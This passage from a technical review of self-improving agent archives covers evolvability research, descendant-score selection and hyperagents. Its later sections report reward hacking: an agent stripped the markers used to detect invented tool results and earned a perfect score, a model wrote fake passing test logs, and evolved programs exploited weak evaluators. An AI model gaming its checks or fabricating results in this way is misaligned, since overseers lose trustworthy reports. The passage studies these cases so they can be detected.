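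Selection in this model favors future potential only if it appears soon. In the example, the contest is over after about four further mutations, so later potential doesn't affect the outcome. A variant that can never improve again can also take over if its immediate benefit is at least 0.4x, which here is less than the gain from two ordinary mutations. Ferrare and Good conclude that the benefit of a genotype's evolvability isn't fixed but depends on the surrounding population. An agent's clade-metaproductivity (CMP) likewise depends on the search policy.

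The example population produces about 1,000 beneficial mutations per generation, far more than an agent search can produce, so an archive that selects agents by their present scores is unlikely to favour potential to improve as a huge population can. However, designers can keep a weak agent in the archive for as long as they like, so a temporary drop in score need not end that agent's lineage.

### Changing targets and useful variation

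Evolvability can also be an advantage when conditions keep changing. Turney (1999), in *Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution*, simulated organisms with 50 pairs of bits. One bit in each pair added to fitness if it matched a target, and the other determined whether the first could mutate. After every 8,000 births, the program changed about 10% of the target. The share of bits free to mutate rose from 50% to about 95%, although being free to mutate had no direct effect on fitness.

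Turney observed that the results depended on how often the target changed. If it stayed the same for too long, organisms did better by locking their correct bits against harmful mutations. If it changed too quickly, the advantage of adaptability had no time to appear. Most agent archives use a fixed benchmark, so they lack this kind of pressure to stay adaptable.

Selection can only act on past success, so it is not obvious how it could prepare a lineage for new problems. Kounios, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory*, compare evolution with learning, in which past examples help with new ones if they share some structure. They simulated organisms with 100 genes on a fitness landscape with many local peaks. When each gene controlled one trait, evolution never reached the highest peaks in 1,000 attempts. After a network of interactions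 between genes had evolved, evolution reached those peaks from all 1,000 starting points tested.

The network made useful combinations of traits more likely and harmful ones less likely, rather than simply producing more variation. The equivalent for an agent would be a scaffold that leads to better edits, not just larger or more frequent ones.

There is no general answer to how strongly a search should favour evolvability over present performance. In *How Much Should You Select for Evolvability?*, Webb, Handl and Knowles (2015) solve the problem exactly for a population of two and discuss why their method is hard to extend to larger populations.

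### Evolvability Search counts different behaviours

In *Evolvability Search*, Mengistu, Lehman and Clune (2016) selected parents directly for how varied their offspring's behaviour was, regardless of the parents' own performance. They evolved small neural networks that control simulated robots. To score one robot, their program created 200 mutated offspring, ran each in the simulation, counted the distinct behaviours and then discarded the offspring.

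One task was to reach a goal in a maze where heading straight for it leads into dead ends. Two robots counted as behaving differently if they ended up in different places. A conventional search, which rewarded robots for ending close to the goal, solved the maze in 3 of 50 runs. Evolvability Search solved it in 49, and novelty search, which rewarded robots for ending up somewhere earlier robots had not, solved it in all 50.

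In the other task, a two-legged robot had to walk as far as possible. Evolvability Search beat the conventional search, but novelty search produced the best walkers. In both tasks, selecting for varied offspring produced the most varied offspring but not the best performance.

That last result is unsurprising, since the search selected for variety. A test in a larger maze is more informative. Mengistu and colleagues took the most evolvable robot from each run and put 200 of its offspring in the larger maze without further evolution. Offspring from Evolvability Search explored more of it than those from the other two methods, so the variety was not limited to the original maze.

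The drawback is that sampling offspring takes a lot of computation. The maze experiment had a population of 250, and in each generation the program tested 50,000 offspring, 200 for each member of the population, and then discarded them. The two rival methods used far less computation per generation. In longer runs, their evolvability levelled off below that of Evolvability Search, but these runs gave them at most five times as many generations, which was too few to make up the 200-fold difference in computation.

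The same approach would be too expensive for coding agents. Testing 200 children of a single agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks would cost about $70,000, based on the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost of about $350 per agent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine avoids this expense by using the results of descendants that it creates and tests anyway.

Novelty search encourages evolvability indirectly, which takes less computation than selecting for it directly. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) found in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* that it rewards individuals that move easily between behaviours, even when the range of possible behaviours is limited. Group-Evolving Agents, which chooses parents partly by novelty, may gain some of the same benefit.

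In the walking task, the robots' genomes also controlled their own mutation rates. *Improving Evolvability Through Novelty Search And Self-Adaptation* reports that this kind of control increased evolvability under novelty search but decreased it under a search for performance. One plausible reason is that mutations usually make a good performer worse, so a search for performance favours genomes that mutate less. Agents that influence their own edits might come to change themselves less for the same reason.

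### Quality Evolvability ES also rewards good offspring

Varied offspring are of little use if none of them can do the task, so *Quality Evolvability ES* (Katona, Franks and Walker, 2021) searches for a parent whose offspring are both varied and good at it. ES stands for evolution strategies, a method that improves a neural network by trying many slightly altered copies of it.

In each generation, the program makes 10,000 copies of the current network with small random changes and runs them all. It scores each copy on how well it does the task and on how far its behaviour is from the average. The second score is (b − b̄)², where b is the copy's behaviour, such as the robot's final position, and b̄ is the average over the copies. The best-ranked copies are those that no other copy beats on both scores. The program then shifts the network in the direction of the changes that ranked well.

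The method builds on Evolvability ES, by Gajewski, Clune and colleagues (2019), which rewards only variety. Katona and colleagues compared the two methods with ordinary evolution strategies, which reward performance alone, on a simulated four-legged robot and a humanoid.

| Task | Performance alone | Variety alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk forward, four-legged robot | Walked slightly farther | Walked almost as far | About the same as variety alone |
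| Walk forward, humanoid | Walked the shortest distance | Walked the farthest | In between |
| Walk in a given direction | Worked for the four-legged robot but not the humanoid | Expected to fail | Did better with both robots |
| Get round a U-shaped trap | Trapped in every run | Not reported | Escaped in every four-legged run and most humanoid runs |

Rewarding variety alone worked for walking forward because robots reach varied final positions by walking far in every direction, including forward. When the robot had to follow an instruction about direction, variety no longer guaranteed success, and rewarding both variety and performance worked better. In the trap, a robot must first move away from its target to get out. A search that rewards only distance rejects such moves, while one that also rewards variety can keep them.

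Katona and colleagues ran each method at least ten times per task, but they tested evolvability only in the environment where it had evolved. They leave open whether it would carry over to other environments.

Evolvability ES and its successor need no extra offspring, because they measure how varied a network's offspring are from the 10,000 altered copies they already make. A humanoid run still took 8 million trials and one to two days on 120 processor cores. Giving each copy 200 offspring of its own, as in Evolvability Search, would have required about 1.6 billion more trials. Both methods rely on averaging the effects of small numerical changes to a network, but an agent's scaffold is code, and edits to code cannot be averaged like this.

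### Borrowing test results from relatives

In *Phylogeny-informed fitness estimation*, Lalejini, Moreno and colleagues (2023) reduce testing by using the family tree, or phylogeny, to fill in missing results. They evolved short programs for four beginner-level programming problems, each with 100 training tests. In each generation, they ran each program on only 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the tests. For each remaining test, they used the result from the program's nearest ancestor that had been run on it or, in another version, its nearest relative of any kind. If they found no result within five steps on the tree, they counted the test as failed.

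To choose a parent, the system goes through the tests in random order and, after each one, keeps only the programs that did best on it. A program with a rare strength can therefore become a parent if the test that measures that strength comes up early. If no program has taken that test in the current generation, the system can detect the strength only through the borrowed results.

On artificial problems designed to measure this effect, the method usually preserved more varied strengths. On the programming problems, it did better than the same method without borrowing in 9 of 32 comparisons, worse in 3 and about the same in 20. When different groups of programs took different tests, it did better in 5 of 16 comparisons and worse in none. In the other 16, where all the programs took the same tests, it did better in 4 and worse in 3.

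Borrowing helped most on a problem that asks for the median of three numbers, when each program took one test and different groups took different tests. The ordinary method succeeded in none of 30 runs, while borrowing from ancestors succeeded in 22 and borrowing from any relative in 27. It hurt most on Fizz Buzz, a problem that asks for certain words in place of multiples of 3 and 5. When every program took the same five tests, borrowing cut the number of successful runs from 20 to 2.

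Lalejini and colleagues suggest that inaccurate estimates may have led the search to select worse programs. Wang and colleagues found in *Beneath the Surface* that evolved agents lose some abilities as they gain others. An agent's relatives may therefore be a misleading guide to which tasks it can solve.

The descendant score also pools relatives' results. The median problem shows that such pooling can help even when it measures only what a program can do now. This fits the simpler explanation that descendant scores predict well because they use more tests of similar code.

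### Evolvability can appear to rise by itself

A population can fill with evolvable types, or seem to, without any rule that selects them. Lehman and Stanley (2013), in *Evolvability Is Inevitable*, showed this with a simulation of 40,000 organisms on a grid, where each square stands for a niche, or way of life. Every organism starts in the central square with a 5% chance per generation of moving to a neighbouring square. This chance is its evolvability, which offspring inherit with occasional small mutations that are equally likely to raise or lower it. No organism has an advantage.

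After 3,000 generations, the organisms' average evolvability had not changed. But the average per niche had risen, because the organisms that moved most readily had spread over many niches while the others stayed crowded near the centre. For example, if 90 organisms with an evolvability of 4% share one niche and ten with an evolvability of 14% have a niche each, the average is 5% per organism but 13% per niche. A researcher who examined one organism from each niche would wrongly conclude that evolvability had increased.

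In a second simulation, the average over all organisms rose too. The population started with one organism, every organism had two offspring, and each niche could hold only five. Offspring that landed in a full niche died. Survival within a niche was random, but lines that changed niches more often were more likely to reach empty ones, where they could multiply. Lehman and Stanley describe this as an increase without pressure to outcompete others, though selection in a broader sense still operated, since the lines that moved more left more survivors.

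They found the same pattern with simulated robots, where a robot's niche was its final position in a maze. Evolvability was higher when niches depended on behaviour than in a control version that assigned them at random. The limit on numbers therefore did not explain the whole effect, and rewarding differences in behaviour also mattered.

### The control that an agent archive needs

An agent archive could produce a similar illusion. Even with randomly chosen parents, lineages that change easily would tend to spread across a wider range of designs and scores. Some of those scores would be high, and a researcher who looked only at the best branches could credit the selection rule for agents that would have appeared without it.

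The basic control for selecting parents by their descendants' scores is a run that chooses parents at random, with the same starting agent, foundation model, and budget for edits and tests. Researchers would then sample agents at random from both archives, not just from the best branches, and compare the new children those agents produce. If the children from the archive built with descendant scores did no better, there would be no evidence that the selection rule improved evolvability. The published comparison of the Huxley-Gödel Machine with SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine had no such control.

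*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes AI agents that search for better algorithms for training language models and keep three parents in each round. In 11 of 21 rounds, the highest-scoring parent was not the one that eventually led to the best descendant. That count should be compared with chance, since a random choice among the three parents would be wrong in about 14 rounds.

The scores look less useful when parents from the same round are compared in pairs. In 26 of 50 pairs, the lower-scoring parent's best descendant was eventually better than the other parent's, which is about what would be expected by chance. But all these parents had already passed selection, so the result doesn't show that scores would be equally uninformative across a whole archive.

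### Varied offspring, good offspring and better improvers

These studies use the word evolvability for different things. Evolvability Search selects for varied offspring, however badly they perform. Turney calls one of two equally fit parents more evolvable if its fittest child is likely to be fitter than the other's. Recursive self-improvement needs offspring that are themselves better at making improvements, which neither definition requires.

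In a hypothetical example, three agents each solve 50% of tasks. Each has four children, each child has one child of its own, and every agent takes ten tests.

| Parent | Children's scores | Grandchildren's scores | Descendant score | What stands out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20%, 30%, 50%, 80% | 20%, 30%, 50%, 80% | 46% | Varied offspring |
| Q | 60% each | 60% each | 59% | Good offspring |
| R | 40% each | 60% each | 50% | Offspring that are better improvers |

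The descendant score measures the average performance of an agent and its offspring, so it ranks Q first. It does not reward variety itself, even though P's more varied line contains the best agents so far. Exact CMP depends on the best agent each line will eventually produce, so it could rank any of the three first.

In a survey of such systems, *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes CMP as a measure of self-improvement potential. The descendant score does not measure that potential directly. R's children add 20 percentage points with a single edit, while Q's add nothing, yet Q has the higher score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine never has different agents edit the same starting agent, so R's advantage appears in its score only after several generations. If R's great-grandchildren scored 80% and Q's stayed at 60%, only then would the two parents have equal scores.

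## Hyperagents can rewrite the procedure that improves them

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, OpenAI's o1 model decides what each agent should improve, following instructions that no agent can edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) moves this step inside the agent, so that its children inherit the step and can rewrite it.

### Two jobs in one program

A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work that the evaluator scores, such as grading a proof. The meta agent edits code, including its own. A child inherits both parts, so a change to the meta agent affects every later edit in that lineage.

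The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that better coders are better self-improvers. This assumption fails for a skill like poetry because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, writing better poems would not help an agent edit its own code. A separate, fixed improver would limit how much the agent could improve, and adding another agent to improve the improver would create the same problem one level up. A meta agent that can edit itself avoids this regress.

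The design no longer needs task skill and self-improvement skill to be the same, but the search still chooses parents by their task scores. There is no evidence of how well a new meta agent works until it produces children. A better meta agent can spread because its children tend to score well, or because it is paired with a good task agent.

Some independent evidence suggests that task scores are a better guide to choosing parents in coding than elsewhere. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang and colleagues checked how often the usual score-based rules would pick the best of four parents, which a random choice would do 25% of the time. The rules were right 56% and 60% of the time on coding tasks, but only 9% and 18% of the time on customer-service tasks for a bank. However, the study used the same editing procedure for every parent, so it tested how much room each parent had to improve, not how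 good its meta agent was.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) instead scores agents on AI research tasks, so the tested skill is closer to the skill of improving an agent.

### What hyperagents can and cannot edit

| Editable | Fixed |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The foundation model |
| Tools | The evaluator |
| Memory and logs | The task data |
| Error handling and the code that reads the model's answers | The number of iterations |
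| The order and number of calls to the model | The rule for choosing parents, except in one experiment |

The first hyperagent is deliberately simple. Its task agent calls the foundation model once and returns the reply. Its meta agent has a command line, a file editor and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. It also receives the location of earlier test results, but no instruction to read them.

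The rule for choosing parents is nearly the same as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The main difference is that the midpoint of the score curve is the average of the three best scores so far, instead of a fixed 50%.

Other groups have set different limits on what agents can change. In *MetaShare* (2026), a later system that uses hyperagents as a baseline, meta agents changed the task agent's foundation model. The hyperagents in that comparison could have done so too but never did. *MetaShare* reports that it outperformed them in fewer iterations even without changing the model.

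### Coding, paper review and robot training

On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although their starting design was not specific to coding. Over 80 iterations, their median best score on the 50 search tasks rose from 14.0% to 34.0%, compared with 38.0% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. On the full benchmark, their score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

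Zhang and colleagues then ran two other domains together for 100 iterations. In paper review, the agent reads an AI paper and predicts whether a leading conference accepted it. In robot training, it writes a reward function, the formula that tells a learning algorithm how well a simulated four-legged robot is doing. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. These are the median test results of five runs per method:

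| System | Paper review, accuracy | Robot training, score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0% | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand for these domains | 59% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, original meta agent makes every edit | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 63% | 0.348 |

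The robot result shows an agent handling a new goal. Rewarding height directly makes the robot stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. Jumping gets it higher, but it must first crouch. Hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that produced jumping, while the customised Darwin Gödel Machine often wrote rewards that produced only standing.

The 71-percentage-point gain in paper review overstates how much better the agent became at judging papers. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. One agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so answering "accept" to everything in the correct format would score about 50%. Measured from that baseline, the gain is closer to 20 points.

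Hyperagents also had no statistically significant advantage over the customised Darwin Gödel Machine in either domain. Their main achievement was matching its performance without a person having to rewrite the instructions for each domain.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), a study of attacks on self-modifying agents, reports that the released code of both systems accidentally leaked the answer key. The researchers patched the leak before running their own experiments. It is unclear whether it affected the published scores.

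### Measuring a meta agent's ability to improve others

A high final score could come from a good task agent, a good meta agent or both. To measure the meta agent separately, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k, or imp@k:

imp@k(M, A, G, T) = max score(A′) − score(A)

Here M is the meta agent, A is the task agent it starts from, G is the search procedure and T is the set of tasks. The maximum is over the k new task agents, A′, that M produces from A and its descendants. If A solves 20% of tasks and the best of 50 new agents solves 45%, imp@50 is 25 percentage points.

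M stays fixed throughout, so the result reflects how well M improves task agents, not how well it improves itself. The researchers picked the new agent that did best on validation tasks and measured its gain on separate test tasks, because taking the highest of 50 test scores would have favored agents that scored well by luck.

### Meta agents moved to an unfamiliar domain

The transfer experiment used a domain new to the hyperagents: grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The agent gives each solution 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and its score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts.

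Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs on paper review and robot training. They chose these agents by how much their descendants had improved on them, using a growth score:

growth score of i = average over i's descendants j of (αⱼ − αᵢ) × 0.6^d

Here α is an agent's score and d is the number of generations between i and j. A child that scores 10 points more than its ancestor contributes 6 points to the average, and a grandchild with the same gain contributes 3.6. Only agents with at least three descendants qualified. The growth score resembles the Huxley-Gödel Machine's descendant score, but it counts gains over the ancestor and gives later generations less weight. The experiment didn't include agents chosen in other ways, so it can't show whether the growth score picked the best improvers.

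Each transferred meta agent then had 50 iterations to produce a better grader. The median imp@50 was zero for both the original meta agent and agents transferred from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine, compared with 63 percentage points for the transferred hyperagents.

To find out which part was responsible, the researchers went through the code changes each hyperagent had inherited and removed those to one part or the other. They then repeated the 50 iterations:

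| Part transferred | imp@50 in each of five runs (percentage points) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 1, 0, 0, 13 | 0 |
| Task agent only | 56, 10, 0, 0, 19 | 10 |
| Meta agent only | 66, 63, 57, 55, 62 | 62 |
| Both | 63, 63, 60, 54, 63 | 63 |

The meta agent alone gave nearly the whole benefit in all five runs. This is good evidence that hyperagents had learned something about improving agents that was also useful in other domains.

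It is less clear how much they had learned. The original task agent again scored zero because of its answer format, and in most runs the original meta agent failed to fix this in 50 attempts. Once the format is right, a sensible prompt can score well. ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader that consists of one detailed prompt, scores 67% on the same test tasks. Much of the 63-point gain may therefore come from noticing that the answers were failing and fixing them. A person might have achieved some of this gain by telling the original meta agent to read the test results first, but the experiment didn't test this.

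Improving a grader that already worked was harder. Zhang and colleagues paired a transferred meta agent with ProofAutoGrader as the initial task agent and ran the full system for 200 iterations. Accuracy rose from 67% to 70% on the 100 test tasks, and from 56.1% to 60.1% on the whole benchmark, which includes tasks used in the search. The new grader was better at recognising partly correct solutions, which ProofAutoGrader often marked as completely right or completely wrong.

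### A more direct measure than the descendant score

A strong agent can keep a high descendant score even if its edits add nothing. Imp@k avoids this problem by subtracting the starting score. Researchers can also use imp@k to compare two meta agents by giving both the same task agent and number of attempts, as in the rows for "neither" and "meta agent only" above.

In the previous section's invented example, parent Q's children scored 60% but made no further gains, while parent R's children scored 40% and then gained 20 points. The descendant score ranked Q above R. The growth score does too, giving Q 4.8 points and R −1.2, which is negative because R's children scored lower than R did. If R's children could make similar gains from a common starting agent, imp@k would rank them above Q's children.

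However, imp@k takes much more compute than the descendant score, because imp@50 requires 50 new agents for every meta agent it measures. Applying it to all of the roughly 55 agents in one of the Huxley-Gödel Machine's main runs would require about 2,750 more agents. Zhang and colleagues therefore use it to study finished runs, not to choose parents.

The two measures also cover different things. Clade-metaproductivity (CMP), which the descendant score estimates, covers everything an agent's line may eventually achieve, including later improvements to the improver. Imp@k excludes those later improvements by keeping the meta agent fixed. It also depends on the starting agent and the domain, and it counts a rise from 0% to 10% the same as a rise from 70% to 80%, although the second is usually harder.

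### Memory, records and other inherited tools

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer mainly to general tools that the meta agents built for themselves without being asked. One was a performance tracker, which stored each generation's score and compared the average of the latest five with the average of the previous five.

Another was a persistent memory, where meta agents left notes for later ones. In one run, generation 55 predicted 63% of paper decisions correctly but rejected too many good papers. Generation 64 was slightly less accurate but more balanced. Generation 66 accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. Meta agents recorded all three results in the memory, attributed the last to an overcorrection in generation 65, and proposed combining the strengths of generations 55 and 64. Later meta agents could use this history to avoid repeating the mistake.

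Some meta agents also added a check for graders that gave nearly everyone the same answer. Others adjusted their plans to the number of iterations left, making large changes early and cautious ones near the end.

These examples make the transfer result more plausible, but they come from reading selected code. The researchers did not repeat the experiment without the memory or the tracker, so the contribution of each is unknown.

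Hyperagents don't always develop such tools. In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran them on six games and used a language model to classify the 345 changes that remained at the end. None affected the meta agent, although the hyperagents were allowed to edit it. When the researchers applied the same method to an existing agent and explicitly allowed changes to the improver, such changes made up 20% to 45% of those kept.

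In one of the games, Xu and colleagues also compared an editable improver with a fixed one. The score rose from 0.751 to 1.326 with the editable improver and to 1.207 with the fixed one, so about four-fifths of the gain didn't require changing the improver. Hyperagents trained on one game improved on a different type of game in only five of eight pairings.

### When agents choose the next parent

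In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues also let agents edit the rule for choosing parents, which began as random choice. At each iteration, the newest agent in the archive chose the next parents using its own version of the rule. The children of those parents could inherit their parents' versions or change them.

In all five runs, the agents soon replaced random choice with a form of upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard method for balancing good options against little-tried ones:

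priority = score + c × √(ln(total children + 1) / (agent's children + 1))

The constant c sets how strongly the search favours agents with few children. If c is 0.5 and the archive contains 50 children in total, an agent with a score of 0.8 and nine children has a priority of about 1.11. An agent with a score of 0.5 and no children has a priority of about 1.49, so the rule selects it despite its lower score. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and for recent agents, and some explored more when scores stopped changing.

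| Rule for choosing parents | Average test score in paper review and robot training |
|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any search | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.428 |
| Written by the agents | 0.491 |
| Handcrafted | 0.532 |

The differences between the three rules are not statistically significant. If they are real, the agents improved on random choice but did not match the handcrafted rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agents' rules were too complicated and too sensitive to their settings.

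The random rule achieved about 79% of the handcrafted rule's gain, although some of that gain came from fixing answer formats. The handcrafted rule used agents' own scores, so the experiment did not test whether descendants' scores are useful.

An editable rule also changes the search. In this experiment, the newest agent's rule chose the parents, even if that agent had scored badly. Choosing an old agent as a parent could bring back an old rule, because the child would inherit it and become the newest agent. A good rule could therefore be lost before its benefits appeared.

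A selection rule can also favour the agents that carry it, and so could spread without producing better agents. For example, a bonus for recent agents favours the newest agent, which carries the rule that gives the bonus. Zhang and colleagues do not report this happening, and the fixed evaluator limits it as long as the rule still gives weight to scores.

An agent's potential also becomes harder to define, because CMP depends on the search policy. If agents can rewrite that policy, an edit to one agent can change the CMP of every other agent in the archive.

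*EvoX* (2026) separates these two levels. One loop searches for solutions to a problem, while another writes a new search strategy when progress stalls, using the record of how earlier strategies performed. The system can therefore judge each strategy by its own results.

### Improvement levels off

If self-improvement builds on itself from one domain to the next, hyperagents with earlier experience should outperform new ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the full system on mathematics grading for 200 iterations, with meta agents that could keep editing themselves. Runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached a median of 64%, compared with 61% for runs that began from scratch, but the difference was not statistically significant.

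The transferred hyperagents had reached 63% after 50 iterations with their meta agents frozen. Four times as many iterations, with self-editing allowed, added only about one percentage point. Experience gave them a faster start, but there is little sign that the gains kept accumulating.

Zhang and colleagues report that improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations in their experiments. They suggest the fixed tasks and evaluator may be responsible, and propose letting these change along with the agents. Because they measure progress by iteration, their results can hide increases in compute, as later agents may call the foundation model more often. They describe self-accelerating improvement as a possibility, but neither their experiments nor the outside tests have shown it. They acknowledge that the current design cannot support "truly unbounded progress".

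## An agent that removed the evidence of its own errors

In most archive systems, agents cannot edit the evaluator, but they can edit the code that produces the evaluator's input. For example, in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues asked agents to stop inventing the results of tools they had never run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect invented results.

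### Test runs that never happened

To use a tool, the foundation model writes a request in a fixed format, and the scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes skipped the request and wrote both the command and a made-up result as ordinary text.

In one log, the model wrote fake output for some of Django's tests without running any of them. The output showed six tests passing in 0.001 seconds, and the model added that this speed was expected because the tests only simulated the database program. Sakana AI points out that the fake log stayed in the conversation, so the model later treated its code as tested.

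### What the score measured

Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 rounds on this problem, testing each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. They reasoned that a model that invents tool results on one task will probably do so on others.

Whenever a tool really ran, the scaffold wrote markers into the log. A checking function searched the model's text for those markers. Only the scaffold was supposed to write them, so a marker in the model's text meant the model was imitating earlier tool records.

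Each task was worth up to 2 points. An agent could earn up to 1 point for avoiding invented tool use. If the log was clean, it could earn up to 1 more for actually using tools in every call to the model. An agent's score was its average over the three tasks.

The agents could edit the code that wrote the markers, though they had instructions to leave the markers alone. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification because agents gamed the score more often when the functions were visible, but the researchers don't report how much more often.

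### A partial solution and a false one

The agent with the second-highest score, node 96, averaged 1.67, which is what full marks on two tasks and 1 point on the third would give. Its ancestors first improved the logging of tool calls, which made invented tool results easier to detect, and then tried several ways of dealing with them. One was to delete a result from the model's text if the tool had not run. Zhang and colleagues accept node 96 as a genuine partial solution. Deleting an invented result keeps it out of the later conversation, although the model may still produce it.

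Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications in its lineage. The edit that created it replaced the marked entries for a tool's name, input and result with a single record that held the same information without the markers. A comment in the code read "Use structured format instead of text markers". The model now had no markers to copy, so the checking function found none, whether or not the model was still inventing results.

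This edit does not prove that the model meant to cheat. The model could not read the checking functions, and changing a log format is ordinary tidying. However, it had been explicitly told not to touch the markers. The search would have rewarded the edit whether or not the model meant to cheat.

The researchers found the problem by looking at the code changes. The archive stores every agent's history, and Sakana AI says this record let the team catch the change quickly. Ranking by score alone would have put node 114 above node 96. Sakana AI says agents removed the markers in "some cases", but neither account gives a count, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

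It also doesn't show whether such an exploit would spread. If Zhang and colleagues kept their usual rule that agents with perfect scores cannot become parents, node 114 could not have had children, but an agent that used an exploit to score slightly less than 2.0 could have passed the exploit on to its children.

### Would descendant scores help an exploit spread?

Nobody appears to have tested whether choosing parents by their descendants' performance makes proxy gaming more or less common, so the following is reasoning, not a finding. The example uses three invented lineages, each a chain of four agents, and every agent takes ten tests. An agent that neither gets lucky nor cheats passes five.

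| Lineage | Tests passed by each agent | Total | First agent's descendant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Lucky | 9, 5, 5, 5 | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Exploiting | 5, 9, 9, 9 | 32 of 40 | 80% |

The first agent in the lucky lineage passed nine tests by chance. The second agent in the exploiting lineage found a way to pass tests without doing the tasks, and its descendants inherited this method.

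The lucky agent and the three exploiting agents each score 90% on their own. When their descendants' results are pooled with theirs, the lucky agent's score falls to 60%, but the agent that found the exploit stays at 90%, because its clade has passed 27 of 30 tests. Pooling reduces the effect of luck because descendants don't inherit it, but they do inherit an exploit, just as they would a real improvement, so pooling rewards both.

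The first agent in the exploiting lineage also gets credit for its descendants' cheating, though it never cheated itself. It passed five tests, as did the first agent in the honest lineage, but early in a Huxley-Gödel Machine run it would get the higher random draw more than 99% of the time. Choosing it again would do limited harm, since its next child would start from code without the exploit. The greater danger is that the search keeps expanding the agents that carry the exploit.

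The Darwin Gödel Machine's novelty bonus only weakly limits the spread of an exploit. The agent that found the exploit would lose half its weight after one working child, but the last agent in the line also carries the exploit and keeps its full weight because it has no children yet. Under descendant scoring, the working child's nine passes would instead count in its parent's favor. Inherited exploits can therefore spread under either rule, but descendant scoring probably makes this somewhat more likely.

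### What could stop it

Held-out tests catch an agent that has stored the answers to particular tasks, because it will fail on new ones. They would not have caught Node 114's edit, which disabled the detector itself and so would have worked on new tasks too. Zhang and colleagues cite the main experiment's gains on benchmarks that the agents had not evolved on as evidence of general skills. Tricks specific to one benchmark are unlikely to explain all of those gains, but a flaw shared by both benchmarks could still have contributed.

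Descendant scores could even expose an exploit if later agents faced new tasks. Suppose the exploit in the example stopped working after one generation and interfered with real work, so that the four agents passed 5, 9, 4 and 4 tests. The lineage would then have 22 passes out of 40, fewer than the lucky lineage and barely more than the honest one, although the agent that found the exploit would still score 90% itself. However, the Huxley-Gödel Machine draws every agent's tests from the same fixed set of tasks, so an exploit that works for a parent will usually work for its children too. One possible remedy is to change the evaluator during the search, as the Red Queen Gödel Machine does.

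A stored history also lets people find where an exploit began. In the example, the jump from five passes to nine would point to a single edit. Researchers could read that edit, discard the three agents that carry the exploit and continue from the first agent. They would lose any useful changes made after the exploit appeared unless they reapplied them. Real improvements can cause jumps too, so a person or another program still has to check the code.

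### An exploit that filled an archive

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured how far one exploit spread. Their experiments at IBM Research evolved programs for particular problems rather than agents that edit themselves, but used a similar loop of rewriting, scoring and selection. They ran each of three search methods 40 times on each of five tasks, for a total of 600 runs of 200 rounds each.

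One task was to schedule 300 transactions for the highest throughput. The best program from a method called AdaEvolve scored 5.06 times as high as the best program from independent sampling, in which the model writes every program from scratch. But the AdaEvolve program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the evaluator did not check for missing ones. When Oved and colleagues re-ran the programs and counted only complete schedules, the ratio fell to 1.02.

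Only 3 of the 120 runs on this task ended with such a program ranked first. But in the worst of those runs, the 69 highest-ranked programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all programs had the score it produced. None of the three search methods is built around descendant scores, so an inherited exploit can take over a search even without selection based on those scores. Researchers often report the best of many runs, so a rare exploit can also determine the published result.

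How often invalid programs won depended heavily on the evaluator:

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs won by an invalid program |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Planning data transfers | A plan that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Planning data transfers | A plan that misreported its price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving language models | A server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120, filtered out before the comparison |
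| Two geometry problems | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 for each |

The evaluators for the geometry problems checked the programs' output themselves. All of these runs used GPT-5 mini. In a repeat with Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of the 118 winning schedules left out transactions, although three winning transfer plans misreported their price. With so few cases, the difference in scheduling may be due to chance.

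Evolved code for graphics chips has had similar problems. *EvoEngineer* (2025) retested published programs from Sakana AI's earlier system, the AI CUDA Engineer, whose original results were affected by proxy gaming. The speedup fell from the reported 1.13 times to 0.82, meaning the programs were slower than the code they were meant to replace, and the number of successful tasks fell from 63 to 22. Part of the drop may come from differences between the test scripts, because the original scripts were not public. After the flaw that allowed the gaming was fixed, a new run of the system reached a median speedup of 1.10, so it could also find real improvements.

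### Opportunities that agents did and didn't use

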